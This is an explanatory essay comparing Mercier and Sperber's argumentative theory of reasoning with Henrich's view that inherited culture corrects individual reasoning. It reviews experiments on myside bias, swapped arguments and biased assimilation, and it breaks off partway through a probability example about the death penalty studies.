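# The argumentative theory of reasoning and the claim that culture corrects individual reasoning

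## What do the two claims say?

The argumentative theory of reasoning is a psychological theory of why humans can reason. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, the cognitive scientists who proposed the theory, hold that this ability evolved mainly for use between people. It lets speakers produce arguments that persuade others and lets listeners judge the arguments they are given. Mercier and Sperber accept that reasoning also helps people thinking alone, but they regard that as a lesser benefit.

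Separate research on cultural evolution concerns where people get the knowledge they live by. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich observes that humans on their own in the wild often cannot find food or build shelter, yet human groups have spread across the globe. He explains this by arguing that groups inherit practices no single member could have worked out. People who drop such a practice because they see no point in it can come to harm, so inherited culture corrects some of the mistakes individuals make when they reason alone.

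Both claims challenge the old picture of the solitary thinker who reaches the right answer by thinking hard, but on quite different grounds. Distinguishing them requires a few terms.

### Inference, reasoning and argument

An inference is any mental process that derives a new belief from information a person already has. People make most inferences without being aware of the steps. Mercier (2011) points out in *The Argumentative Theory* that a pedestrian who sees a car coming fast stays on the kerb without thinking "the car is close, and it is moving quickly, therefore I had better wait". Psychologists call a conclusion reached this way an intuition.

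Reasoning is inference that involves finding or judging reasons. Mercier's example is a shopper who has never bought chocolate spread and compares brands by price and calories before choosing one. The same shopper may pick up the usual box of cereal without considering any reasons. Mercier complains that lay people, philosophers and even some psychologists use "reasoning" for nearly anything the mind does. The narrow sense matters because a theory of what reasoning is for doesn't explain what most thinking is for.

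An argument is a conclusion that a reasoner puts forward or examines together with premises that are supposed to support it. "Take an umbrella, the forecast is for rain" is an argument. Mercier and Sperber distinguish arguments from inferences because the steps that led someone to a belief need not match the steps of the argument they give for it. Their example is Descartes's "I think, therefore I am". Hardly anyone came to believe in their own existence that way, yet most people find the argument convincing once they hear it. Similarly, the shopper with the cereal could cite its fibre content if asked, even though the fibre might have played no part in the choice.

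Mercier and Sperber add that even careful reasoning rests on intuition, because at each step of an argument a person just sees, or fails to see, that the conclusion follows.

### The bat and the ball

A well-known puzzle shows what the older view of reasoning was meant to explain. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The ball costs 5 cents. If *b* is the price of the ball, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, so *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10 and 2*b* = 0.10. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

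Dual-process theories explain the error by distinguishing two kinds of thinking. System 1 processes are fast, effortless and unconscious, and their answers are mostly reliable but go wrong in systematic ways. System 2 is slow, conscious reasoning. According to the entry on reasoning and argumentation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, these theories treat System 2 as having evolved to fix System 1's mistakes. System 1 produces the answer of 10 cents, and a person who stops to do the sum uses System 2 to correct it to 5 cents.

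Mercier and Sperber accept that this happens, but doubt that it happens often enough to explain why humans have a capacity that takes effort to use. They point out that reasoning can introduce new errors, and that people who reason about an intuition they already have tend to justify it more than they correct it. In the later version of their theory, which they call interactionist, reasoning is one more intuitive mechanism rather than a supervisor of intuitions, and it specializes in reasons and in exchanging them with other people. Somebody who is sure that the ball costs 10 cents may never check the sum alone, but will have to respond to a friend who says "then the bat is $1.10, and that makes $1.20".

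We cannot use the puzzle to tell which of the two accounts is right, because both allow that a person alone might blurt out 10 cents and might catch the mistake on reflection.

### What "for" means

When Mercier and Sperber ask what reasoning is for, they are asking about its evolved function. A trait's evolved function is the effect that explains why natural selection produced and kept the trait. A trait may have several functions. Human feet serve for both walking and running, but their flat-soled posture suits walking better, and Mercier and Sperber take this as strong evidence that walking is the main function. Similarly, they think the strengths and weaknesses of reasoning fit arguing with others better than they fit solitary problem-solving.

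A trait's function in this sense is therefore a poor guide to what people can do with it today. People also use their feet to press the pedals of a car. Using reason to fill in a tax return doesn't refute the argumentative theory, and private reasoning could still be useful even if reasoning evolved for debate.

The weakness Mercier and Sperber emphasize most is myside bias, which they call by its more common name, confirmation bias. It is the tendency to look for reasons that support what one already believes. Mercier describes a person who broods after quarrelling with a partner and finds many reasons why it was all the partner's fault, but none in the partner's favour. This bias would be a strange defect if reasoning evolved to improve private judgement, but one would expect it in someone preparing to argue a case, who has little use for the other side's best points.

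Mercier and Sperber's theory covers both producing and evaluating arguments. They think evaluation makes production worthwhile, because arguments could hardly go on persuading people who gained nothing by listening to them. So they expect people to be biased when making a case but fairly good at telling strong arguments from weak ones when listening to others. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, an admirer, summed up the theory by saying that evolution designed reasoning "to help us win arguments", but this leaves out the listener's evaluation.

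### Culture as a store of solutions

Social learning means acquiring beliefs or practices from other people instead of by one's own trial or thought. For example, a child may learn to tie shoelaces by watching a parent. Peter Turchin (2017), reviewing Henrich's book, gives the field's definition of culture as "socially transmitted information that can affect human behavior", which is broad enough to include skills like tying shoelaces.

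Cultural evolution is change in a population's beliefs and practices as people copy and keep some variants more than others. Suppose the cooks in a village tend to copy whichever neighbour bakes the best bread. After some years most of them will use that neighbour's method, though nobody planned the change and perhaps nobody knows which detail makes the difference. Useful changes can accumulate when each generation adds a little to what it inherits. Henrich (2023), in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, calls this cumulative cultural evolution and says that over time it produces sets of skills too complex for any individual to devise in a lifetime.

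Practices that arise this way are often causally opaque, meaning their users cannot tell which steps matter or why. One of Henrich's examples is the wood ash that traditional recipes in the Americas add to corn meal. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin the body cannot otherwise get from the corn, and so it prevents pellagra, a serious deficiency disease. When interviewers asked about the ash, the cooks said it was just their custom and was not necessary.

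Henrich's claim about culture has a mild part and a strong part, which need separate evidence. The mild part is that individuals, however clever, cannot replace what a culture knows. Henrich tells of 27 Americans under Lieutenant Isaac Strain who set out across the Isthmus of Darien in Panama in 1854, against the advice of the local Cuna people. Though they were experienced frontiersmen, they could not feed themselves in a forest where the Cuna had long prospered, and six of them died of starvation or poisoning before a British survey party with Cuna guides found the rest. Strain's men did ignore advice, but they failed mostly because they lacked canoes, fishing gear and a sense of what was safe to eat, so the story illustrates missing knowledge more than bad reasoning.

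The strong part of the claim is that reasoning about an inherited practice can leave people worse off than following it blindly. Henrich relies on cases such as manioc, a root crop that needs lengthy processing to remove its cyanide. A shortcut that looked sensible would slowly poison a family. In a book excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's online teaching essay *How should people approach traditions?*, he writes that "cultural evolution is often much smarter than we are". He means that generations of selective copying can produce a solution that nobody understands, and that natural selection has therefore favoured people who often trust what they inherit over their own intuitions and experience.

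The word "corrects" can also mislead. When selective copying works as Henrich describes, it tends to preserve whatever helped people to stay healthy, raise children and be worth imitating. The Notre Dame essay objects that such practices need not be more truthful or more moral than the ones they displaced. The cooks who used wood ash, for example, had a good recipe but a false belief about it. Henrich also doesn't think the process always works. He lists footbinding and the eating of dead relatives, which spreads fatal brain disease, among the harmful customs that social norms have kept going.

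### Who proposed what

The idea that reasoning is part of conversation is old. Aristotle defined deduction as a kind of discourse. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science dates the split between private reasoning and public argument to the modern era, after Descartes, though Mercier and Sperber trace the individualist view of reasoning to the ancient Greeks too. In 1928 the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget described logical reasoning as an argument we have with ourselves, but he later moved away from this view, and most experimenters studied people solving logic problems alone.

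Mercier credits Sperber with the argumentative theory in its present form. Sperber put forward the main idea in papers of 2000 and 2001. In 2011, he and Mercier published a long article in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that prints critics' commentaries alongside its papers. They mainly reviewed existing experiments and argued that their theory made better sense of them. Their book *The Enigma of Reason* followed in 2017.

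Turchin traces research on cultural evolution back to the 1970s. Henrich's 2016 book brought it to a wide audience, including people with no particular interest in anthropology who wanted to know how far to trust their own thinking.

Phil Goetz's *Reason as memetic immune disorder* (2009), an essay on the forum LessWrong, begins with religious converts, who often try to follow scripture that people raised in the faith have learned to ignore. Goetz compares this learned ignoring to antibodies. He argues that a culture carries dangerous ideas together with illogical blind spots that keep people from acting on them, so a person who reasons away the blind spots may be left with only the dangerous idea. His evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he wrote the essay independently of Henrich's book, which came out six years later.

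The psychiatrist Scott Alexander used the title of *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013) to describe refusing to be persuaded by arguments that one cannot distinguish from equally convincing false ones. He reposted the essay in 2019 to open a series on his blog Slate Star Codex, then connected this worry about convincing arguments to Henrich's cases in *Book Review: The Secret Of Our Success* (2019). The review concludes that "for basically all of history, using reason would get you killed". Henrich is more guarded, writing that faith in one's cultural inheritance "often" favours survival, which allows for many cases in which reasoning does no harm or does some good. Alexander also qualified his position within days. *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad* (2019) denies that the series renounced rationality and notes that questioning traditions is itself a very successful tradition, now some five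 hundred years old.

### Why neither claim implies the other

Someone can accept either claim and reject the other without contradiction. Mercier and Sperber could be right about what reasoning evolved for whether or not customs such as the use of wood ash correct individual reasoning. People who evolved to reason by arguing might still inherit mostly useless customs and do well to argue their way out of them. If Mercier and Sperber are wrong, and reasoning evolved to correct people's private mistakes, such as thinking that the ball costs 10 cents, it could still be far too weak to detect a poison that takes years to act. People would then still need customs to protect them from it.

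The two claims can even lead to opposite advice. Mercier advises people with biased minds to talk to somebody who disagrees, because the other person will supply the missing reasons. If a family takes this advice and debates whether to keep putting ash in the corn meal, the member who wants to stop has a decent argument, since the ash is a nuisance and even the cooks say it is unnecessary. The member who wants to continue can appeal only to custom. Even if everyone judges the arguments fairly, the family will probably stop using the ash. Yet a family that refused to discuss its customs would keep the ash but have no way to get rid of footbinding.

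The two processes can also help each other. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart*, list political, legal and scientific institutions among the ways cultural evolution can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds". If they are right, some of the customs people inherit are about how to argue.

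## Why would reasoning have evolved for argument?

Communication lasts only as long as both sides gain from it. If listeners usually lost by listening, they would stop, and speakers would then gain nothing by speaking. Mercier and Sperber base their theory of reasoning on this principle, which they take from biologists' work on animal signals. But speakers can often profit by deceiving. Some animal signals are hard to fake. A weak stag cannot carry large antlers, for example, so large antlers are good evidence of strength. Speech offers few such guarantees. Saying "I am not mute" proves the claim, but a speaker who says "the river is safe to cross" might be mistaken or lying.

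### How listeners protect themselves

Listeners therefore need a way to filter what they hear. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) give that name to the mental checks people apply to what others tell them and to who is telling them. They consider deception a bigger danger than speakers' ignorance. Other people are wrong about as often as we are and know many things we don't, so a listener who had only honest mistakes to worry about might do well to believe everything. But the listener gains from hearing the truth, while the speaker gains from whatever statement has the desired effect, true or false.

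People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust one another a great deal. Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but also track where others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone looks absent-minded or aggressive.

Some psychologists think instead that people first believe what they hear and question it afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed participants statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues answer that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna is. In 2005 Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments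 with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared. People seem to be careless mainly about claims that make no difference to them, as one would expect if vigilance takes effort.

Some of this vigilance concerns the speaker. A good informant must be competent and willing to share what they know, and both can vary with the subject. For example, one might trust Joan about Japanese prints in general, but less when she is selling one. Three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate and kind, and by the age of four children can predict that a dishonest informant will say false things. Yet even adults' judgements of speakers are crude. People form an impression of a stranger's trustworthiness after seeing a photograph for a tenth of a second, and it agrees closely with the judgements people make without a time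 limit. Even trained observers are bad at detecting lies from behaviour, including lies told by three-year-olds.

Listeners also check what they hear against what they already believe. If a claim doesn't fit, the simplest response is to reject it, which removes the risk of being misled but wastes a chance to correct a mistake. If the claim comes from someone the listener trusts highly, the listener has to revise either that trust or the old belief. Mercier and Sperber expect listeners to make whichever change restores consistency more easily.

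### What an argument adds

These checks inevitably block some true messages. In a 2016 review article, Mercier gives the example of Sarah, who believes she should take subway line A. If her partner Martin just tells her to take line B, she may ignore him, since she has no special reason to think he knows the subway better than she does. But she will probably change her plans if he says line A wasn't working that morning.

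Martin could instead have tried to raise his standing, as a doctor might by mentioning her profession before giving health advice. A speaker without credentials can offer an argument. The speaker finds premises that the listener already believes, or will accept on trust, and shows that rejecting the conclusion would be less consistent with them than accepting it. Sarah already believes that nobody can travel on a line that isn't running. She still has to trust Martin, but only about the breakdown, a plain fact that he is unlikely to have got wrong or made up.

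In the purest cases of argument, the audience doesn't need to trust the speaker at all. Mercier and Sperber (2019) point out in *Replies to Critics* that a competent audience will find a mathematical proof just as convincing when a scoundrel presents it.

Both sides gain from such exchanges. Speakers get across messages that listeners would not have accepted on trust alone, and listeners gain useful information they would otherwise have rejected. Mercier and Sperber think natural selection favoured the ability to reason because of these benefits. Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that they never adequately argued for the benefit to speakers.

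Sperber (2017), in *The Function of Reason*, rejects many readers' interpretation of the theory, that people reason in order to manipulate each other. He says this makes no evolutionary sense, because if some people could gain by harming others in this way, the others would probably have evolved a defence. The theory does, however, need listeners who are somewhat distrustful. Interviewed by Boyd (2018), in *Evolution and the Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber say that their explanation conflicts with one based on selection between groups. If such selection had aligned the interests of everyone in a group, members could have believed each other without being given reasons, and a mechanism for exchanging reasons would not have been worth the resources it used.

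Mercier and Sperber concede that archaeology can hardly show whether early humans argued, and they cite anthropologists who have watched people argue in small-scale societies today. Their case depends mostly on whether reasoning now has the strengths and weaknesses we would expect of an ability that evolved for argument.

### Intuitions about reasons

Mercier and Sperber also propose that humans and other animals draw inferences with many specialized mechanisms. One might judge how far away an object is, and another how much strength it will take to lift it. Only a small share of their conclusions surface as intuitions. In *Précis of The Enigma of Reason* (2019), Mercier and Sperber give the example of a diner who glances at a dish on another table and feels sure they would love it.

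Some intuitions are about representations, such as beliefs and sentences, which are themselves about something. When a friend searches the wrong drawer for her keys, we see at once that she thinks they are there. We grasp what she means by a half-finished remark in much the same way. Mercier and Sperber hold that humans have a similar mechanism for reasons. Given a possible reason and a conclusion, it produces an intuition about how well the reason supports the conclusion. On this account, Sarah needs no rule of logic to see that a broken-down line is a good reason to take another, and logic is mainly a tool for setting out arguments more clearly.

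Reasoning can still be slow and deliberate even if each step rests on intuition. Mercier and Sperber argue that when a student works through a long proof, what is new is the order of the steps and the conclusion they lead to.

If the argumentative theory is right, reasoning looks like a general power of thought only because people can have reasons for beliefs about anything. It also stands out because people know when they are doing it. Sperber compares it to echolocation. Some animals use ultrasound to find their way and humans don't, but nobody concludes that those animals have a second, higher system of thought.

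One can accept Mercier and Sperber's claim that reasoning evolved for argument without accepting their account of how it works. In 2011 they said they would test the claim about function without assuming any particular mechanism, and they saw no obvious conflict between it and several rival accounts of how people reason. Someone who thinks deliberate reasoning is something over and above intuition, for example, could still agree that it evolved for argument.

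### Lazy speakers and demanding listeners

If reasoning evolved for exchanges between people, it should work differently in someone making a case than in someone hearing one. Mercier illustrates this with Sarah and Martin again, who are now choosing an apartment to rent. Sarah prefers one in Soho, and Martin one in Brooklyn.

Martin will look for reasons in favour of Brooklyn, such as the lower rent and his shorter commute. Mentioning that the Soho apartment is larger wouldn't help his case, and Sarah can point that out herself. This is myside bias, and Mercier and Sperber expect it to work in both directions, with people good at supporting their own claims and just as good at finding fault with claims they reject. They distinguish it from merely relying on a belief. Someone who remembers leaving the keys in a pair of trousers will look there first, but isn't arguing that the keys are there.

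Mercier also expects speakers to be lazy and settle for the first decent argument that comes to mind. For example, Martin says that his commute would be shorter, and Sarah answers that hers would be longer. Martin points out that she goes to work only twice a week, while he goes every weekday. His opening argument would have been stronger if he had thought of this beforehand. But Sarah might have said that she has had the longer commute for years, that the new one would take her through unpleasant parts of the city, or that she would have to travel at rush hour. Preparing for every objection would take a lot of effort, most of it wasted, so it is easier for Martin to wait and see which one she raises. Waiting only works if somebody is there to object, though, and a person thinking alone can be just as lazy but never hear the reply.

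As a listener, Sarah should be both demanding and fair, because she would lose by accepting a bad argument or rejecting a good one. The theory therefore predicts that people should be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but demanding and fair when they evaluate other people's. Experimenters have tested this by showing people their own arguments as if they were somebody else's.

It is less clear how fairly people judge arguments when they have something at stake. In 2011 Mercier and Sperber wrote that people can assess arguments without bias "provided they have no particular axe to grind", and that people with an opinion to defend set out from the start to rebut opposing arguments. By 2016 Mercier was making the stronger claim that listeners recognize strong arguments even when these challenge their own views or come from people they distrust. Yet he also listed as an open question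 whether prior beliefs bias how people evaluate an argument as they hear it. The theory needs something close to the stronger claim, since Sarah and Martin both have an opinion to defend whenever they disagree.

Judging an argument is also different from accepting its conclusion. Sarah may agree that Martin's commute counts in favour of Brooklyn and still prefer Soho, because that one point doesn't outweigh everything else. Her failure to change her mind doesn't by itself show that she evaluated his argument unfairly. This defence is reasonable, but it means that a listener who remains unpersuaded is hardly evidence against the theory. To test the theory, researchers need a separate measure of how good the listener thought the argument was.

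### Reasoning with and without an opponent

Mercier uses the asymmetry to work out when reasoning should help and when it should do harm. Reasoning should work best when people spend much of their effort judging other people's arguments, which he thinks depends on how much dialogue and disagreement there is.

Suppose Sarah is thinking on her own. If she is already set on Soho, she will mostly find reasons for Soho, accept them without much scrutiny, and perhaps end up surer than before. If she is torn, she will find reasons on both sides and choose the apartment for which more reasons come readily to mind. She hears no one else's arguments, so nothing prompts her to judge the reasons more strictly.

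Suppose Martin sends his arguments by text message and then can't get to his phone. If Sarah feels strongly about Soho and his arguments are inconclusive, she will think of objections that he cannot answer, and she may become more convinced that he is wrong. Newspaper readers and television viewers are routinely in the same position, with no one to answer their objections. Mercier uses such unanswered objections to explain why some persuasion studies find a backfire effect, in which people hold a view more strongly after reading arguments against it. A strong argument could still change Sarah's mind without any discussion, and so could a decent one if her preference were weak.

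When Sarah and Martin talk, the result should depend on whether they disagree. If both already want Soho, they will add reasons for it that neither examines, and may grow more enthusiastic. If they disagree, each has to judge the other's arguments as well as produce some. The best-defended option should then win, and Mercier thinks it will usually be the best one available. He adds that the people talking must share some incentives. Sarah and Martin both want a home they can live in together, whereas two candidates in a televised debate are trying to impress the audience.

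A group that agrees on its aims can still argue usefully about how to reach them. Mercier and Sperber cite twelve Quakers who campaigned in Britain against the slave trade. Since all of them opposed slavery, they might have talked each other into demanding immediate emancipation, which was unrealistic at the time. Instead, they concentrated on ending the trade. Mercier and Sperber suggest that disagreement about means may have kept their discussions productive.

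Solitary reasoning is the hardest part of this scheme to test, because Mercier and Sperber regard it as preparation for arguments that may come later. In 2011 they predicted that genuine myside bias should occur only in argumentative situations. Later in the same article they wrote that finding the bias only in argumentative settings would be evidence against the theory. The two statements are consistent if thinking alone about a contestable opinion counts as rehearsing an argument. But the more solitary thinking one counts as rehearsal, the harder it becomes to find a case of solitary bias that the theory could not explain.

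### Choosing what is easiest to defend

People who lack a clear preference tend to choose the option they can most easily justify. Someone torn between two apartments, for example, may pick the one with more reasons in its favour. Decision researchers call this reason-based choice. Mercier and Sperber take the idea from earlier research and add an explanation, which is that people who may have to answer for a decision want one they can defend if it turns out badly.

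In one experiment they review, Itamar Simonson asked participants to choose between packs of beer. Beer A was cheaper and beer B was better, and when offered only these two, people regularly chose each. Some participants also saw beer C, which cost more than B and was no better. Adding C changed nothing about A or B, yet more people now chose B. They could now argue that B was as good as C and cost less. The effect was stronger when participants had to justify their choices, and those who chose this way departed further from the preferences they had stated beforehand.

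Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir found something similar with gambles. They asked people to imagine that they had just played a game with an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, and offered them a second round. The gamble gains $50 on average (0.5 × $200 − 0.5 × $100). Most people accepted whether they had won or lost the first round, but most refused when they didn't know the result. A winner can say that it's fine to risk half of the winnings, and a loser can hope to make up the loss, but somebody who doesn't know the result can't use either reason. When the researchers changed the problem so that the same reason applied after a win and after a loss, people chose the same way whether or not they knew the result.

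In an experiment by Christopher Hsee, 68% of participants chose a large chocolate shaped like a cockroach over a smaller, cheaper one shaped like a heart, although 54% thought they would enjoy the heart more. People can easily cite size and price as reasons for their choice, but disgust at a chocolate's shape sounds irrational.

Such results show that looking for reasons can lead people away from what they want. They don't show that the reasons are meant for other people, because an ability that evolved for private decisions might fail in the same way. Mercier and Sperber have better evidence on this point from studies where people relied more on reasons when they knew others would learn of their decision, or when they were giving advice.

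Mercier and Sperber also warn that these experiments make reasoning look worse than it is, because demonstrations of error are easier to publish than reports of success. They think reasoning usually leads to good decisions, mostly because good decisions tend to be easier to justify. They attribute this partly to culture, since people inherit many of the reasons they use, and inherited reasons are likely to support good decisions. For example, students avoid throwing good money after bad by citing a rule they learned in class. Inherited reasons can't help when people have inherited a useful practice without a good reason for it, like the cooks who put wood ash in their corn meal.

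### Justifying oneself

In *The Enigma of Reason* Mercier and Sperber gave reasoning a second social function, justifying oneself. They argue that humans cooperate a great deal with people who are not their relatives, so they have to decide whom to rely on. Nobody sees everything a possible partner does, and most actions can be interpreted in several ways. People therefore depend heavily on gossip and on what others tell them, and they need a good reputation to succeed socially. This gives everyone a reason to explain their own conduct and observers a reason to examine the explanation. If Martin turns up late to see the apartment and says that his train broke down, he does so to keep Sarah thinking of him as reliable, rather than to change her plans.

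Mercier and Sperber predict the same asymmetry in justification as in argument. People don't look more sensible by criticising their own actions, so they should produce justifications that favour themselves, and their audience should be harder to please. People's justifications need not be accurate accounts of what went on in their minds. In the interview with Boyd, Mercier and Sperber say that attributing reasons to people is informative enough to guide trust, even though it is not accurate psychology. A person who cites a reason also accepts that it was a proper one to act on, which gives others some idea of what to expect in future.

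Because of this second function, Mercier and Sperber now call their theory interactionist. Karolina Prochownik, one of the book's critics, suggested that reasons might have a third function, helping people to recognize members of their own group. Mercier and Sperber agree that people use reasons to show which side they are on, but doubt that this shaped the evolution of reasoning, since a badge or a bare statement of opinion can also signal allegiance. The same objection might be raised against justification, since apologies and favours also protect a reputation, but a justification gives other people something to evaluate, which is the kind of work Mercier and Sperber think reasoning evolved to do.

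Mercier (2025) writes in *Reasoning and Argumentation* that reasoning finds and evaluates reasons in a social context well, quickly, without effort and largely unconsciously, but would perform quite poorly at any other task. This is a more negative view of solitary reasoning than that of the 2011 article, which allowed that reasoning leads to good decisions in most cases. The earlier version more easily accommodates someone who tackles the bat-and-ball problem alone, distrusts the first answer and works out that the ball costs 5 cents.

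## Are people worse at checking their own arguments than other people's?

It is hard to compare how people judge their own arguments with how they judge other people's, because the arguments usually differ. If Sarah finds more fault with Martin's case for Brooklyn than with her own case for Soho, his may be worse. To test this fairly, researchers have to show someone the same argument twice, once as their own and once as a stranger's.

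### The swapped argument

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016) used a trick psychologists call choice blindness. In an earlier study, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg asked people whether they agreed with various moral statements, secretly reversed some of the answers, and then asked people to defend them. Many participants missed the switch and argued, coherently and in detail, for the opposite of what they had said minutes before.

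Trouche and colleagues recruited 237 Americans online and gave them five short logic problems. In one, a shop sells apples, none of them organic, and participants had to work out what follows about the shop's fruit. The correct answer is that some of the fruit is not organic. The shop may also sell organic pears, so the tempting answer that none of the fruit is organic is wrong. For each problem, participants chose one of five answers and wrote down their reason.

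Participants then saw the problems again. Each time, the screen reminded them of their earlier answer and showed an answer and an argument from "another participant", and they could change their minds. On one problem, the screen falsely attributed the participant's own answer and argument to the other person, and a different answer to the participant. This different answer was the right one for people who had been wrong, and the most common wrong one for people who had been right.

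When the experimenters explained the trick afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. The main analysis covers 108 people who had not. They rejected their own argument 56% of the time, minutes after writing it. They rejected their arguments for wrong answers more often (66%) than their arguments for right ones (41%).

The researchers ran a second experiment with 174 new participants to test whether people simply do better on a second look. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem, then had to justify it and were free to change it. Their average score was 2.9 out of 5 both before and after they looked for an argument. They dropped 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones, which is not a reliable difference. (The paper's discussion section gives the second figure as 5%, but neither figure suggests that people were weeding out their mistakes.)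 When the researchers presented one of a participant's own arguments as someone else's, participants who didn't notice rejected it 58% of the time. They rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine post about the study, raises a concern about excluding everyone who noticed the swap. In the first experiment, 64% of the people who had answered correctly noticed it, against 41% of those who had answered wrongly, so the results may describe people who weren't paying much attention to the problems or their own answers. Trouche and colleagues reply that they deliberately counted anyone who claimed to have noticed, and that only about a third of these people in the first experiment could say which problem had changed. This makes it more likely that the remaining participants really were fooled, but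 it doesn't show that they were typical.

The design has another weakness. To reject a bad argument of their own, participants had to keep the right answer, which the screen now showed as theirs. Some may have recognized that this answer was right without finding any fault in the argument for the wrong one.

### Loyalty to an answer

People may also keep an answer merely because they think it is theirs. The same team tested this by swapping bare opinions, with no arguments attached. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, asked participants to estimate life expectancy in eight countries. Participants then saw somebody else's estimates and could revise their own. The researchers measured how far each person moved:

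weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Someone who starts with an estimate of 60, hears an estimate of 80 and settles on 65 has given the second estimate a weight of 5 ÷ 20, or 0.25. Weighting both equally would give 0.5. On ordinary questions, the average weight in the four experiments ranged from 0.16 to 0.23, so people moved about a fifth of the way toward the estimate they heard.

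On the swapped questions, the "advice" was the participant's own earlier estimate, and the number labelled as theirs was one they had never given for that country. The average weight on the advice was a little higher, between 0.22 and 0.39, but still well under 0.5, so people preferred the number they believed to be their own to the one they had actually given. Asking them to answer as fast as possible made no difference, which counts against the idea that they first thought up reasons for the number. The researchers suggest that this preference is part of people's epistemic vigilance.

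This kind of loyalty probably explains some of the 56% and 58% rejection rates in the logic experiments. We can't subtract its effect, because it was measured on a different task, estimating life expectancy. But loyalty to a label should make people reject their good and bad arguments equally often, and they rejected the bad ones about 25 percentage points more often. That gap is better evidence of good judgement than the overall rejection rate is. However, the gap could also arise because people who answered wrongly were less sure to begin with and so more willing to change their minds. The researchers didn't ask participants how confident they were.

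### Arguments from people we distrust

Mercier's theory also predicts that listeners will recognize a strong argument even from somebody they distrust. Trouche, Shao and Mercier tested this in *Objective Evaluation of Demonstrative Arguments* (2019), which reports four experiments with arguments that prove their conclusions, as the algebra does for the bat-and-ball problem. They looked at how confident people were in the answer being challenged and how much they trusted the person challenging it.

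Confidence made no difference, but trust sometimes did, apparently without changing how people judged the argument. Response times and people's success on new problems of the same kind suggested that trust affected how many times they considered it. Mercier and Sperber later summarized the work more strongly, writing that the manipulation of trust "did not seem to affect participants' evaluation of the arguments".

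The distinction between judging an argument and attending to it is reasonable, but it doesn't help a speaker whom nobody trusts. If Sarah skims Martin's proof because she thinks he is a fool, she may keep her wrong answer even if she judges the lines she reads fairly.

Trust also has a legitimate role in judging everyday arguments. Sarah can check a proof for herself, but she has to take Martin's word that line A has broken down. *Argument Content and Argument Source*, by Hahn, Harris and Corner, uses probability theory to model how a source's reliability can affect the strength of an argument. On this approach, a fair listener may give the same argument less weight when it comes from an unreliable person. The experiments on proofs therefore provide little evidence about arguments over politics or apartments, where listeners have to accept premises they can't check.

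A correct proof does not always persuade people. In one puzzle, a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it again for $90. He makes $10 on each sale, or $20 altogether. Many people answer $10, because they subtract the extra $10 he paid to buy the horse back. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found in 2015 that people who had got a puzzle of this kind wrong did not change their minds when they saw the correct solution, unless the explanation dealt with the source of their mistake.

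Mercier and Sperber reply first that their prediction concerns group discussion, and these participants dealt only with an experimenter. This is a weak defence, because Mercier elsewhere lists strong arguments received without any discussion among the things that change people's minds. Their better reply is that participants had already added up the two profits before subtracting the imaginary loss. Listeners can be open to reasons and still need one that answers their own, and showing these participants the sum again gave them no reason to drop the subtraction.

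Some skill at judging arguments appears early. In one experiment that Mercier reviews, three-year-olds heard two characters disagree about where a dog had gone. They tended to believe the one who claimed to have seen the dog over the one who supported a claim only by repeating it. In another experiment he reports, children as old as eight had trouble telling strong arguments from poor ones when the arguments defended an unequal division of resources.

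### Two studies of the death penalty

Few people care whether a shop's fruit is organic, so the swap experiments are weak evidence of how people judge arguments on questions that matter to them. The classic evidence that they judge such arguments unfairly is *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). The study used 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Every student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't.

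The students rated how well each study was done from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found a deterrent effect 1.5 on average and the other one −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. This is biased assimilation, in which people accept evidence that suits them at face value and look hard for flaws in evidence that doesn't. Lord and colleagues also reported that, after everyone had read the same material, supporters said they were more in favour of the death penalty and opponents said they were more against it.

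The lopsided ratings have replicated well. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found substantial biased assimilation when people read essays on two controversial issues. Polarization appears when researchers ask people how much their views have changed, but replications that compared people's stated views before and after reading did not find it. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens, but infrequently.

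The 1979 experiment also had no comparison group, since every student read the same mixture of evidence. Guess and Coppock (2018), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, ran three large survey experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and assigned people at random to read different information. In the death penalty experiment, the 118 people who saw the original mixture reproduced the 1979 results closely, including the self-reported polarization. But the comparison between randomly assigned groups showed supporters and opponents alike moving towards whatever evidence they had read. (A later *Errata* lists eight corrections to the paper, none of which changes a conclusion.)

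People can therefore call a study poor and still learn from it without being inconsistent. A perfectly fair reader would do the same. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the death penalty deters murder. She also thinks that half of all studies are sound and get the right answer, while the other half are worthless and get it right 50% of the time. She then reads a study that found no deterrence.

- The chance that the study is sound and she is wrong about deterrence is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.
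- The chance that it is worthless and happened to come out this way is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
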